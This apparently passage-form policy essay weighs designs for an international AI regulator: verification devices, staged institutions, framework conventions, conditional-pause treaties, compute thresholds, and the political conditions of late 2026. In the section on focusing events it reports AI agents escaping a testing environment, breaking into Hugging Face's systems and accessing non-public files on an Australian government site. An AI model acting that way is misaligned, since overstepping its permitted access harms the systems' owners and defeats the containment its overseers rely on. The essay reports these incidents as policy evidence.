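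Sharing the designs of verification devices would reduce the advantage any one country gets from them, and rivals would have to examine the designs anyway before trusting the devices. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that openness also makes the devices easier to interfere with, a problem they leave to further research.

Verification tools built now may not suit the way AI is developed later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods depend partly on how developers train language models today. More efficient algorithms, or training spread across distant sites, could make verification much harder. A meter that takes eight years to introduce might arrive after dangerous training has stopped needing many advanced chips.

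The table gives a judgement of how each kind of groundwork fares against these objections.

| Groundwork | Excuse for delay? | Advantage in a race? | Wrong future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification built into chips | Likely | Likely if one country controls the design | Likely if training changes |
| Public database of models and sites | Unlikely | Small, since everyone can use it | Unlikely, since researchers can change what they collect |
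| Shared tests | Possible | Possible, since results reveal who is ahead | Likely for any single test |
| Incident reporting | Unlikely, since reports add evidence of harm | Small | Unlikely |
| Trained officials | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Secret intelligence | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Informal diplomacy | Likely | Small | Unlikely |
| Short draft texts | Unlikely, since they ask for a decision | Small | Unlikely if specialists keep many and revise them |

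Incident reporting, public databases and short draft texts best withstand all three objections, with trained officials close behind. These officials could help their country race against others, but nobody can run the other programmes without them, and working with foreign colleagues would make their skills more useful for cooperation.

The kinds of groundwork that best withstand objections are also among the quickest, while verification built into chips is vulnerable to every objection and takes the longest. If a government waited to see which future arrived, it would still need five and a half to eight years to get chip meters into widespread use. It makes sense to fund several technical approaches at once, with some preference for external devices that inspectors could fit to existing chips, and to accept that some of the money will be wasted.

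## Can a body be agreed in stages, or agreed now and started later?

Advocates could ask governments for a weak body that can grow, a treaty whose details come later, or duties that begin only if AI becomes dangerous enough. These are alternatives to seeking a complete regulator now or waiting some years to campaign. Each design postpones something states find hard to accept, so the main test is whether the postponed part is ever likely to happen.

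### Starting with an informal organisation

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, revised the staged plan they first published in 2018. Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would begin with few staff and no binding powers. It would issue recommendations, guidelines and standards to help governments write compatible AI rules before national laws diverged too much. With enough international support, it could later make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions.

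Erdélyi and Goldsmith reached this design by comparing the advantages of formal and informal institutions. Violations of AI rules would be hard to detect and states could gain a lot by cheating, which favours a formal institution. But states also dislike sharing information about powerful technologies and guard their control over national security, and nobody could foresee the problems well enough to write lasting rules, which favours starting informally. They concluded that a strong regulator would probably suit AI better in the long run, but that states were too far from agreement to begin with one.

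The plan would give the organisation powers once there is "sufficient international support", but it does not define that support by a date, an event or a number of members. The organisation would therefore gain powers only when its members decided to give it some.

By 2020 they no longer insisted on a new organisation and named four existing initiatives that could take on the role: the AI observatory of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), UNESCO's work on AI ethics, a roundtable in Dubai, and the Global Partnership on AI. None of the four had become a regulator by late 2026.

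### Do informal bodies grow into regulators?

Erdélyi and Goldsmith give examples of arrangements that became formal organizations and of others that stayed informal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments began to apply in 1948, developed into the World Trade Organization in 1995. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on standards for banks, has been informal since it began in 1974. The G7 and G20 have also remained informal.

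The trade example is a favorable case for building a body in stages, and it still took 47 years. Members had binding tariff commitments from the start, so they were strengthening rules they already had.

Informal bodies can become powerful without a treaty. The Basel Committee's members write its standards into their own laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat those countries as risky, so a government that ignores the task force can face real economic consequences.

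The task force can do this because the countries with the largest financial markets support it. An AI equivalent would need similar influence over chips or access to models, which it could hardly have without the United States. An informal start gives powerful states a convenient place to act, but it does not make them want to. These few examples also do not show how often informal bodies gain power, since Erdélyi and Goldsmith chose theirs to illustrate what is possible.

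### An interim institution with private money

Even an informal organisation needs governments to set it up. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes starting without them. Philanthropists would give tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years.

The experts would help legislators in any country draft AI laws that fit with other countries' laws. They would also build a trial version of a global licensing and registration system, so that any country that later made licensing compulsory could adopt a working system. Finally, they would plan for a successor. The founders would hope to hand the institution over to the UN within three years.

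Harris and Deb chose the word "interim" because they think such a body needs a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run. Their main precedent is the $1 billion that media owner Ted Turner promised to UN causes in 1997, which UN officials helped direct.

This design is probably the fastest to set up, but only the groundwork would start at once. The experts could not inspect an unwilling developer or bind a state. The budget may also be too small. A $30 million gift would provide $10 million a year, or about $180,000 for each of 55 experts. That would have to cover travel and offices as well as salaries, so few people would leave a frontier company to join.

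Private money could also make governments suspicious. A government that distrusts American technology fortunes might not want advice funded with that money. Harris and Deb accept that "philanthropic wealth is never apolitical" and want checks on the funders' power. Deb has an interest in the question, since he works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

The handover would depend on the UN. Harris and Deb wrote that no intergovernmental body played a role in AI governance, but the UN now has its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It might welcome 50 experienced staff or see the institution as a rival.

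### A framework convention

A framework convention would bind states from the beginning, though not to very much. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain that it normally has three parts:

- objectives for the convention and for the agreements that will follow it
- broad duties, such as taking "measures" against a risk, which bind members as soon as the convention takes effect
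- a regular conference of the members and a secretariat, which keep negotiations going

Under a broad convention, the specific rules come later, in protocols that each member can accept or refuse. Villalobos and Maas think this suits a technology whose effects are hard to foresee, because a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades. They also hope that a single convention could bring together American allies interested in model safety and poorer countries that want a share of AI's benefits.

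Protocols can take a very long time. The table uses Villalobos and Maas's figures for the time between a convention taking effect and its protocol or later agreement taking effect.

| Convention | Later agreement | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 |
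| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | One-third of a year |

One explanation, from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, is that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and they still have the same disagreement when they negotiate the protocol. States moved quickly on ozone because the largest producer had changed its position in the meantime.

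To reduce the delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. States would write detailed duties and checks into the convention wherever they already agree, and leave the rest to later protocols. The convention would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and members that complied could get better access to markets or to AI's benefits. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste partly followed this approach, setting detailed rules for moving waste between countries but leaving a later protocol to decide who pays for damage. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

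A deadline can require states to negotiate, but it can't make them agree. The hybrid also depends on finding something substantial that the major powers already accept. In 2024 Villalobos and Maas suggested a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead. Developers have since released agents that work through long tasks on their own, so such a ban would now meet strong commercial opposition.

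The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows how much states may leave out of a treaty to reach agreement. According to Villalobos and Maas, it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and work done before deployment. Together, these exceptions cover most of what a frontier regulator would want to examine.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

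Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and then designed a treaty of their own. It would work as follows:

1. The treaty establishes a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes sets its level and revises it.
2. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to admit evaluators from a public body at intervals during development, and give them access to the model's internal workings.
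3. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and how it manages risk.
4. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing they use.
5. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments have to make sure that its development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it has to include the United States and China.

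Only the pause is conditional. The audits and reports would begin when the treaty took effect, so a government that objects to foreign rules for its companies would have to accept them from the start. Postponing the audits too would make the treaty easier to sign, but then nobody would be able to notice that a model had become dangerous.

Scholefield and colleagues recognise that governments and the public may have to see AI as more dangerous before they accept such a treaty. In the meantime they recommend incident reporting, partly because evidence of real harm could build support.

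### Does a compute threshold still track danger?

Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international limits ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, from the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. The higher figure is 10,000 times the lower one. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft treaty as guesses that need further study.

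Even a well-chosen threshold would soon be too high if training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Suppose 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold today. If regulators revised it every two months, it would never be more than about 20% too high. If they revised it once a year, it could become three times too high. If states took three years to ratify a treaty with a fixed threshold, it would be 27 times too high when the treaty took effect.

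Some proposals allow for this. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. A treaty conference could not easily work that fast, which is a good reason to give the job to a technical body. Scher and colleagues also expect such details to stay outside the main agreement, and point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to later arrangements between each country and the IAEA.

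Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because it brings in more and more developers. If H100 chips run at 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. After three years of the same efficiency gains, an equally capable model would need about 26,000 chip-hours and cost about $52,000. Many university departments could afford that, and an inspectorate designed for a handful of companies could not keep up.

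Regulators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. They can raise it as the frontier advances if they want to examine the most capable models at any given time, but they have to keep lowering it if they want to control a fixed level of danger. Raising it will keep their task manageable for longer, but it allows dangerous capabilities from earlier models to spread.

Training compute also misses some sources of capability. Researchers disagree about whether to count the computing that developers use to improve a model after initial training, or to run it. Other measures also have drawbacks. Heim and Koessler find a model's design hard to quantify and see no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. PauseAI's threshold also covers models likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that standard is now at least as outdated as a compute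 figure would be.

Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect". That seems right as long as the threshold only determines which models evaluators examine. The threshold alone would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is too dangerous to continue.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

The designs differ most in how they get from one stage to the next.

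| Design | What has to happen first | Who decides | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal organisation | States want stronger cooperation | The member states | It stays informal |
| Interim institution | Three years pass, or the UN is ready sooner | The founders and the UN | It needs more money or closes |
| Framework convention | States negotiate and ratify a protocol | Each state for itself | Only the broad duties apply |
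| Conditional treaty | Evaluators find an unacceptable risk | The network of institutes | Unclear |

Only the conditional treaty could move to its next stage without a new political bargain. This is its main advantage, but it also makes the treaty depend heavily on the evaluators' verdict.

AI companies already have some experience with triggers. Many have made "if-then commitments", promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold is likely to be common, and a treaty has to provide for it.

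The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. The proposal does not specify what happens to a model if the institutes cannot reach either conclusion.

The answer depends on whether danger or safety has to be proved. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expects policymakers to need convincing proof of danger. He suggests experiments that could provide it, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI system helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries must, but they admit that nobody can yet do this fully. When the evidence is unclear, development continues under Righetti's approach but stops under Miotti and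 Wasil's. This choice could matter more than the level of the compute threshold.

The evaluators may not be neutral either. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to examine a model's sensitive details only if the model was developed in its own country. The American institute would then judge American models and Chinese institutions would judge Chinese ones, so each government would have to trust the other's verdicts. An evaluator that found against its own country's leading company would be under great pressure to reconsider.

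The Iran nuclear deal avoided deadlock by letting a single participant's complaint restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could similarly let any major party demand a pause, which would end after a fixed time unless the evaluators confirmed the danger. The time limit, and perhaps a cap on the number of demands, would make it harder for a state to use false alarms to hold back a rival.

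Even when a treaty makes a decision legally automatic, governments still have to carry it out. In the same case, Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions when they returned in 2025.

### Do states keep promises made in other circumstances?

Leicht's doubts about agreements made in advance apply especially to conditional ones. States may find it easy to promise a pause while the trigger looks remote and nobody knows who will be ahead when it comes. If one country then has a clear lead, it will lose the most by pausing and have the strongest reason to break its promise.

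Treaty law offers some protection against withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement separate from the ozone convention. A state may leave a treaty as its text allows, or if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The UN Charter, for example, has no termination clause.

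The Vienna Convention also lets states withdraw from a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if they did not foresee the change. A conditional agreement describes the change in advance, so a government that had signed one about dangerous AI could hardly claim that it did not foresee dangerous AI.

But no court can force a great power to stop a training run, and states usually insist on a right to withdraw from security treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a country that wanted to race leave lawfully, although its notice would warn the other members.

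Fewer governments might sign a treaty with no exit. Governments may also want to know when a pause would end. Some researchers argue that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability, and the same paper notes that this position implies an agreement with no conditions for relaxing its limits. A pause that ended once evaluators accepted a stated proof of safety would be a smaller commitment for governments.

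States are more likely to keep a conditional promise if a breach would be visible and damaging to them from the first day. A government that had spent five years reporting its large training runs and admitting evaluators in return for access to foreign chips would risk losing that access by leaving. This is another reason to start the audits before the pause is needed. A promise to act later, with no duties in the meantime, is therefore worth much less than it appears.

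### One body or several?

These designs mostly lead towards a single central organisation or treaty. Other researchers think several linked institutions would work better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, scientific bodies, development banks, small groups of states and networks of cities.

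The paper gives three reasons to expect the same for AI. Different institutions can make progress on science, access and security at the same time. Each can have the members its task requires, so a small group can act without the whole world. Governments can begin with non-binding agreements instead of waiting for a treaty.

The disadvantages are also familiar from other fields. With nobody in charge, institutions leave gaps, repeat each other's work or contradict each other. Governments can also use whichever institution suits them, or create a rival.

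In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international bodies to compare centralised and decentralised governance. They found that a central body has more power and costs less to take part in, which helps poorer countries. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance, by contrast, has no central authority. From 1987 the ozone agreements encouraged industry to use replacement gases that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

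But central bodies are slow to create, especially with many members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on new technologies go badly when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

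A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice.

Cihon and colleagues also warn that the public failure of a central, flagship AI institution could "strangle subsequent, more well-conceived proposals in the crib", and that one that survives without achieving much could block better efforts. People who want to delay a push worry about this damage. Cihon and colleagues present it as a plausible risk but do not measure it. They mention ways to reduce it, such as regular renegotiation, adding new parts over time, and sunset clauses, which end an institution on a set date unless its members renew it.

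A sunset clause, unlike a conditional agreement, lets the regulator's powers start at once, but they expire unless governments agree to renew them. This protects states against lock-in, but any member that can block the renewal can also end the regulator, perhaps just when its work has become inconvenient.

Some AI governance tasks are easier to divide among institutions than others. Separate institutions can collect evidence, train officials and develop tests, and if one fails, the others can continue. A limit on frontier training is harder to divide, because a developer could move to whichever group of states had the loosest rule. A regime complex may also leave no institution responsible for deciding that the limit has been reached. The states with most of the relevant computing power would have to agree on one threshold and one procedure for declaring a danger, even if they left everything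 else to other institutions.

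## Under which conditions would pushing for a body become useful?

In 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres asked a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, how the world should govern AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024 and made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a common framework for data, and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. The list did not include an international agency. In its press release, the UN (2024) called the plan a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", in which many institutions would share the work.

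The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency. It thought that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. This resembles a conditional agreement that does not define its trigger, because the Advisory Body did not say how to measure either change or how to decide that it had happened. In late 2026, a supporter of an agency could cite the hacking by AI agents as evidence that the time has come, and an opponent could reply that a few break-ins are far from the dangers the Advisory Body had in mind.

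The UN advisory body's interim report of December 2023 listed seven layers of tasks, starting with scientific consensus and ending with compliance and accountability. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) agreed that the world needed broad consensus but opposed making a single governing body the goal "within the foreseeable future", noting that the IAEA had taken decades to set up. States have since followed the cautious part of the UN's advice by creating the panel and the Global Dialogue, which belong to the early layers.

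### Six conditions

The Advisory Body's advice concerns when a body might be necessary. Whether it is useful to campaign for one depends on more than the size of the danger. A push is useful if it makes an effective body more likely, either at once or later, and people on different sides of the debate suggest six conditions that would help it to do so:

- **An event has focused attention.** Drexel and Leicht both expect serious agreements to follow serious trouble, and Kingdon's account of policy windows gives crises a similar role.
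- **A state or coalition will carry the proposal.** Chesterman and Hall want willing countries to begin without waiting for everyone.
- **The request is narrow and specific.** Leicht wants short texts for particular problems. Ball prefers measures that would be worth having in many different futures.
- **The leading powers each see a danger to themselves.** Leicht doubts that they do. Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan suggests how little can happen when they don't.
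- **Inspectors can check compliance at a tolerable cost to secrecy.** Baker and colleagues think this may become possible, while McBride and Thierer think it will not.
- **National rules and competent agencies exist to build on.** Schaake would begin with national governments, and Hausenloy and Dennis wanted practices to work in several countries before states turned them into international agreements.

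The events of 2026 show which of these conditions now hold.

### The incidents that focused attention

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and accessed public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These are actual events rather than forecasts about future systems, and the victims included a government and a well-known company.

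The effect on international politics was quick. On 16 September Guterres listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days later the UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) says the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". AI then became one of the main subjects of the General Assembly's opening week.

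Attention has therefore arrived, but people have drawn at least three lessons from the same summer:

- The Norwegian and Finnish leaders concluded that AI needs stronger international oversight.
- Treasury Secretary Bessent concluded that the United States must stay ahead. In November he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that American laboratories are the best defence, as Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports. The agents that got into Hugging Face and the Australian website came from an American company.
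- Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with AI. It used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This makes a case for wide access to capable models.

In Kingdon's terms, the summer's incidents added to the problem stream but did not settle which solution should address it. A government changing its position on outside checks and citing an incident as the reason would be a better sign than headlines. That has not happened in Washington. Attention could fade within months without another incident, or turn against cooperation if the next attack clearly comes from a rival state.

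### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

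Twenty-two leaders had signed the call at its launch. They were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)), and Guterres welcomed the call the same day.

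This is a more official push than any from company leaders or academics, but its central request is weak. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observes that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no testing. A government can sign it, explore the matter, and then decide that no institution is needed. The text also does not settle whether the institution would be a regulator, because "enable verification" might mean publishing methods or sending inspectors into data centres.

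The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Of the countries that Chesterman and Hall hoped would build momentum, Germany and two Gulf states signed, but India, Japan and South Korea did not. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of lithography machines, is the only signatory among the main chip-supplying countries. The coalition therefore has political weight but little control over the inputs to frontier AI.

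Britain and France are more sympathetic than their absence suggests. France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a session on AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). President Macron also proposed that countries pool money for a shared open-source model, so that none has to become a "vassal" of a great power (UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026)). The sympathetic governments are therefore working on a UN institution, G20 standards and a joint model at once, and these efforts could support one another or compete for the same few officials.

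Carrying a proposal requires more of a government than signing it. Canada, for example, gave other governments a place and a reason to decide when it invited them to negotiate a landmine treaty. The September call has no draft, host or deadline, so a government's offer to provide them would show that this condition fully holds. Such a government would have two opportunities in 2027: Britain's G20 presidency and the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact.

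### What the Security Council could have said yes to

The Security Council met on AI on 23 September, two days after the call. It had also met on the subject in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, but this time heads of leading AI companies addressed it. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

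Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons, to test models against shared standards, to improve how they evaluate AI systems and verify claims about them, and to tell one another about serious safety incidents. None of these requires the Council to endorse a global regulator in advance.

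The American representative, Kratsios, nevertheless responded to the general idea by repeating his government's rejection of a global regulator and asking international bodies to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better cross-border regulation and emergency response but warned against forming technology blocs. The session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

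The session offers useful evidence on whether narrow requests do better, because Amodei's requests have fared differently. By 26 September the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, a small, bilateral version of one of them. The two governments had discussed a notification system beforehand, so the Council does not deserve the credit. But the contrast suggests that Washington will accept a limited duty to exchange warnings in the same week that it refuses a general authority.

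This creates a difficulty for people who want a regulator, because the requests that great powers accept most readily often need no new body. Two governments can warn each other by telephone, for example. To help the case for a regulator, a request has to be narrow and give an international institution something useful to do. Incident reporting could meet both tests if it included more countries. Australia is not a party to the American and Chinese channel, even though an American company's agent got into its website. A small office would fill that gap by receiving reports from every participating government, checking that they used the same definitions and passing on urgent ones, without licensing or inspecting anybody.

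Advocates can judge whether a request is specific enough by asking who would have to do what the day after a government agreed to it. An official could satisfy a request to "explore" an institution by holding a meeting, but would need staff, a form and a legal right to the information to report every serious incident to a named office within three days. Some requests this specific now exist, but no government has proposed a detailed text for a multilateral body to other governments.

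### What the US–China dialogue reveals

The dialogue between the United States and China is the best available evidence of whether the two leading powers see a danger to themselves. They held their first exchange on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described it as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

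Both sides later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next exchange, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use it to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to work on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

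Filling in these missing details would be a good measure of progress. The channel becomes more than a promise once each government names an office to answer alerts, agrees which incidents count, and accepts a time limit for replying. An exchange of testing methods would go further if the two countries' institutes ran the same test on the same model and compared results.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November sent mixed signals. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes their understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Trump said in an interview about the trip that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", but in Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposed any form of globalist regulation.

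The two remarks need not contradict each other. Trump may accept limits that two governments agree on and each applies at home, but reject an institution that could tell his government what to do. If so, the condition partly holds for a bilateral deal but not for an international regulator.

Restraining its own companies is better evidence that a government takes the danger seriously than making statements about it, which is easy. The US government did restrain a company in the summer of 2026, when it took Anthropic's most capable model offline, though it reversed much of that decision within weeks. China has rules on algorithms and training data, but they are not evidence that it would slow a Chinese laboratory for the sake of international safety. It would be a stronger sign if either government delayed a domestic model as part of an agreement with the other.

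The talks have at least survived competition so far. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times. The meeting went ahead, and Bessent insisted that an understanding on military AI was unrelated to the race. But the AI dialogue runs through the same channel as the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

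A new majority in Congress or the presidential election of 2028 could also make Washington more willing to negotiate, even if the technology had not changed. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027. But one opposition politician cannot change American policy.

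### Verification and national agencies

The proposed exchange of testing methods would help governments compare what models can do. Checking a limit on training is harder, because inspectors also have to know that nobody is hiding a large project. Methods for checking large, declared training sites have advanced further than methods for detecting undeclared ones, but none has yet led the two leading powers to open their most advanced laboratories to each other.

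The understanding on military AI shows what states can agree on without verification. An outsider who sees the result of a strike cannot easily tell whether a person decided on it or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless states define which decisions must remain human. A state could then formally keep a person involved while leaving most of the judgement to software. The agreement was easy to make partly because it includes no way to check compliance, which also means nobody can be confident that it works.

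A trial of monitoring devices would be a convincing sign that conditions had changed. Each side could let the other's experts attach a device to an ordinary data centre, try to defeat it, and publish what went wrong. Neither would need to reveal a frontier model. If both were willing to repeat the trial at a site that trains frontier systems, the secrecy problem would have become manageable.

National regulation has unusually broad support, including from people who otherwise disagree. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted governments to build their own expertise. Aguirre, who considers current systems uncontrollable, asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Matthias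 Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the leaders' call because a global agreement would take years. He thinks the EU and the US government could restrain the companies now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

These proposals differ greatly in strictness, and each overestimates what national action can do in a different way. Kratsios's approach leaves other countries exposed to mistakes by American companies. Excluding a company from one market, as Aguirre proposes, may not stop it from developing a dangerous model elsewhere. But all three would produce laws or experienced staff that an international inspectorate could use.

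The EU already has such powers. Britain has skilled evaluators but no general legal right to examine models, and the United States has an expert institute but no federal requirement for safety tests. Trump told the General Assembly that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, which suggests prosecution after harm more than testing before release. The clearest sign that the condition holds in the United States would be a federal agency examining a frontier developer against the company's wishes and acting on what it finds.

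Many other countries have little to examine. The UN report of 2024 noted that none of the world's 100 leading computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. It called for a network of centres to train public officials and share computing power, partly because working together could create "habits of cooperation". Without such help, officials in most UN member states would have to vote on an AI regulator's findings without being able to assess them.

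### The state of the conditions

The judgements in the table describe what a regulator with authority over American and Chinese developers would need. A body that only collected evidence would need less.

| Condition | Sign to look for | State in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event has focused attention | A government changes its policy and gives an incident as the reason | Attention is high, but people disagree about the lesson | A graver incident, or a long period without one |
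| A state or coalition will carry the proposal | An offer to host talks, with a draft and a date | Twenty-two leaders support exploring an institution | A British initiative at the G20, or a host for negotiations |
| The request is narrow and specific | Officials know what they would have to do and by when | Incident reporting comes closest | A draft text for reporting among many countries |
| The leading powers each see a danger to themselves | One of them restrains its own developers under an agreement | They are talking, but Washington rejects a global body | Serious harm at home, or a change in American politics |
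| Compliance is checkable at a tolerable cost to secrecy | Rivals test a monitoring method at each other's sites | Partly feasible for declared sites, with no political acceptance | A successful joint trial |
| National rules and agencies exist | An agency examines an unwilling developer | Strongest in the EU, incomplete in the United States | A federal testing law with funding |

### Which conditions are necessary?

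A focusing event and experienced agencies are helpful but not always necessary, because strong agreement on other matters can sometimes make up for their absence. The members of the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, all wanted to save money, and they reached an effective agreement without a sudden disaster or an inspectorate.

A narrow scope also seems to help, but it is not essential. The shared American and Soviet interest behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty was strong enough to support a broad bargain covering weapons, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. States with a weaker shared interest have more reason to start with a narrow scope.

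The landmine treaty suggests that a coalition can succeed without the great powers if it mainly wants to bind its own members. It needs the great powers' interest when it wants to control what they do. For a frontier AI regulator, American and Chinese consent therefore matters much more than the number of other signatures. Those two governments could also carry a proposal themselves, without a coalition, although other countries would have good reasons to dislike the result.

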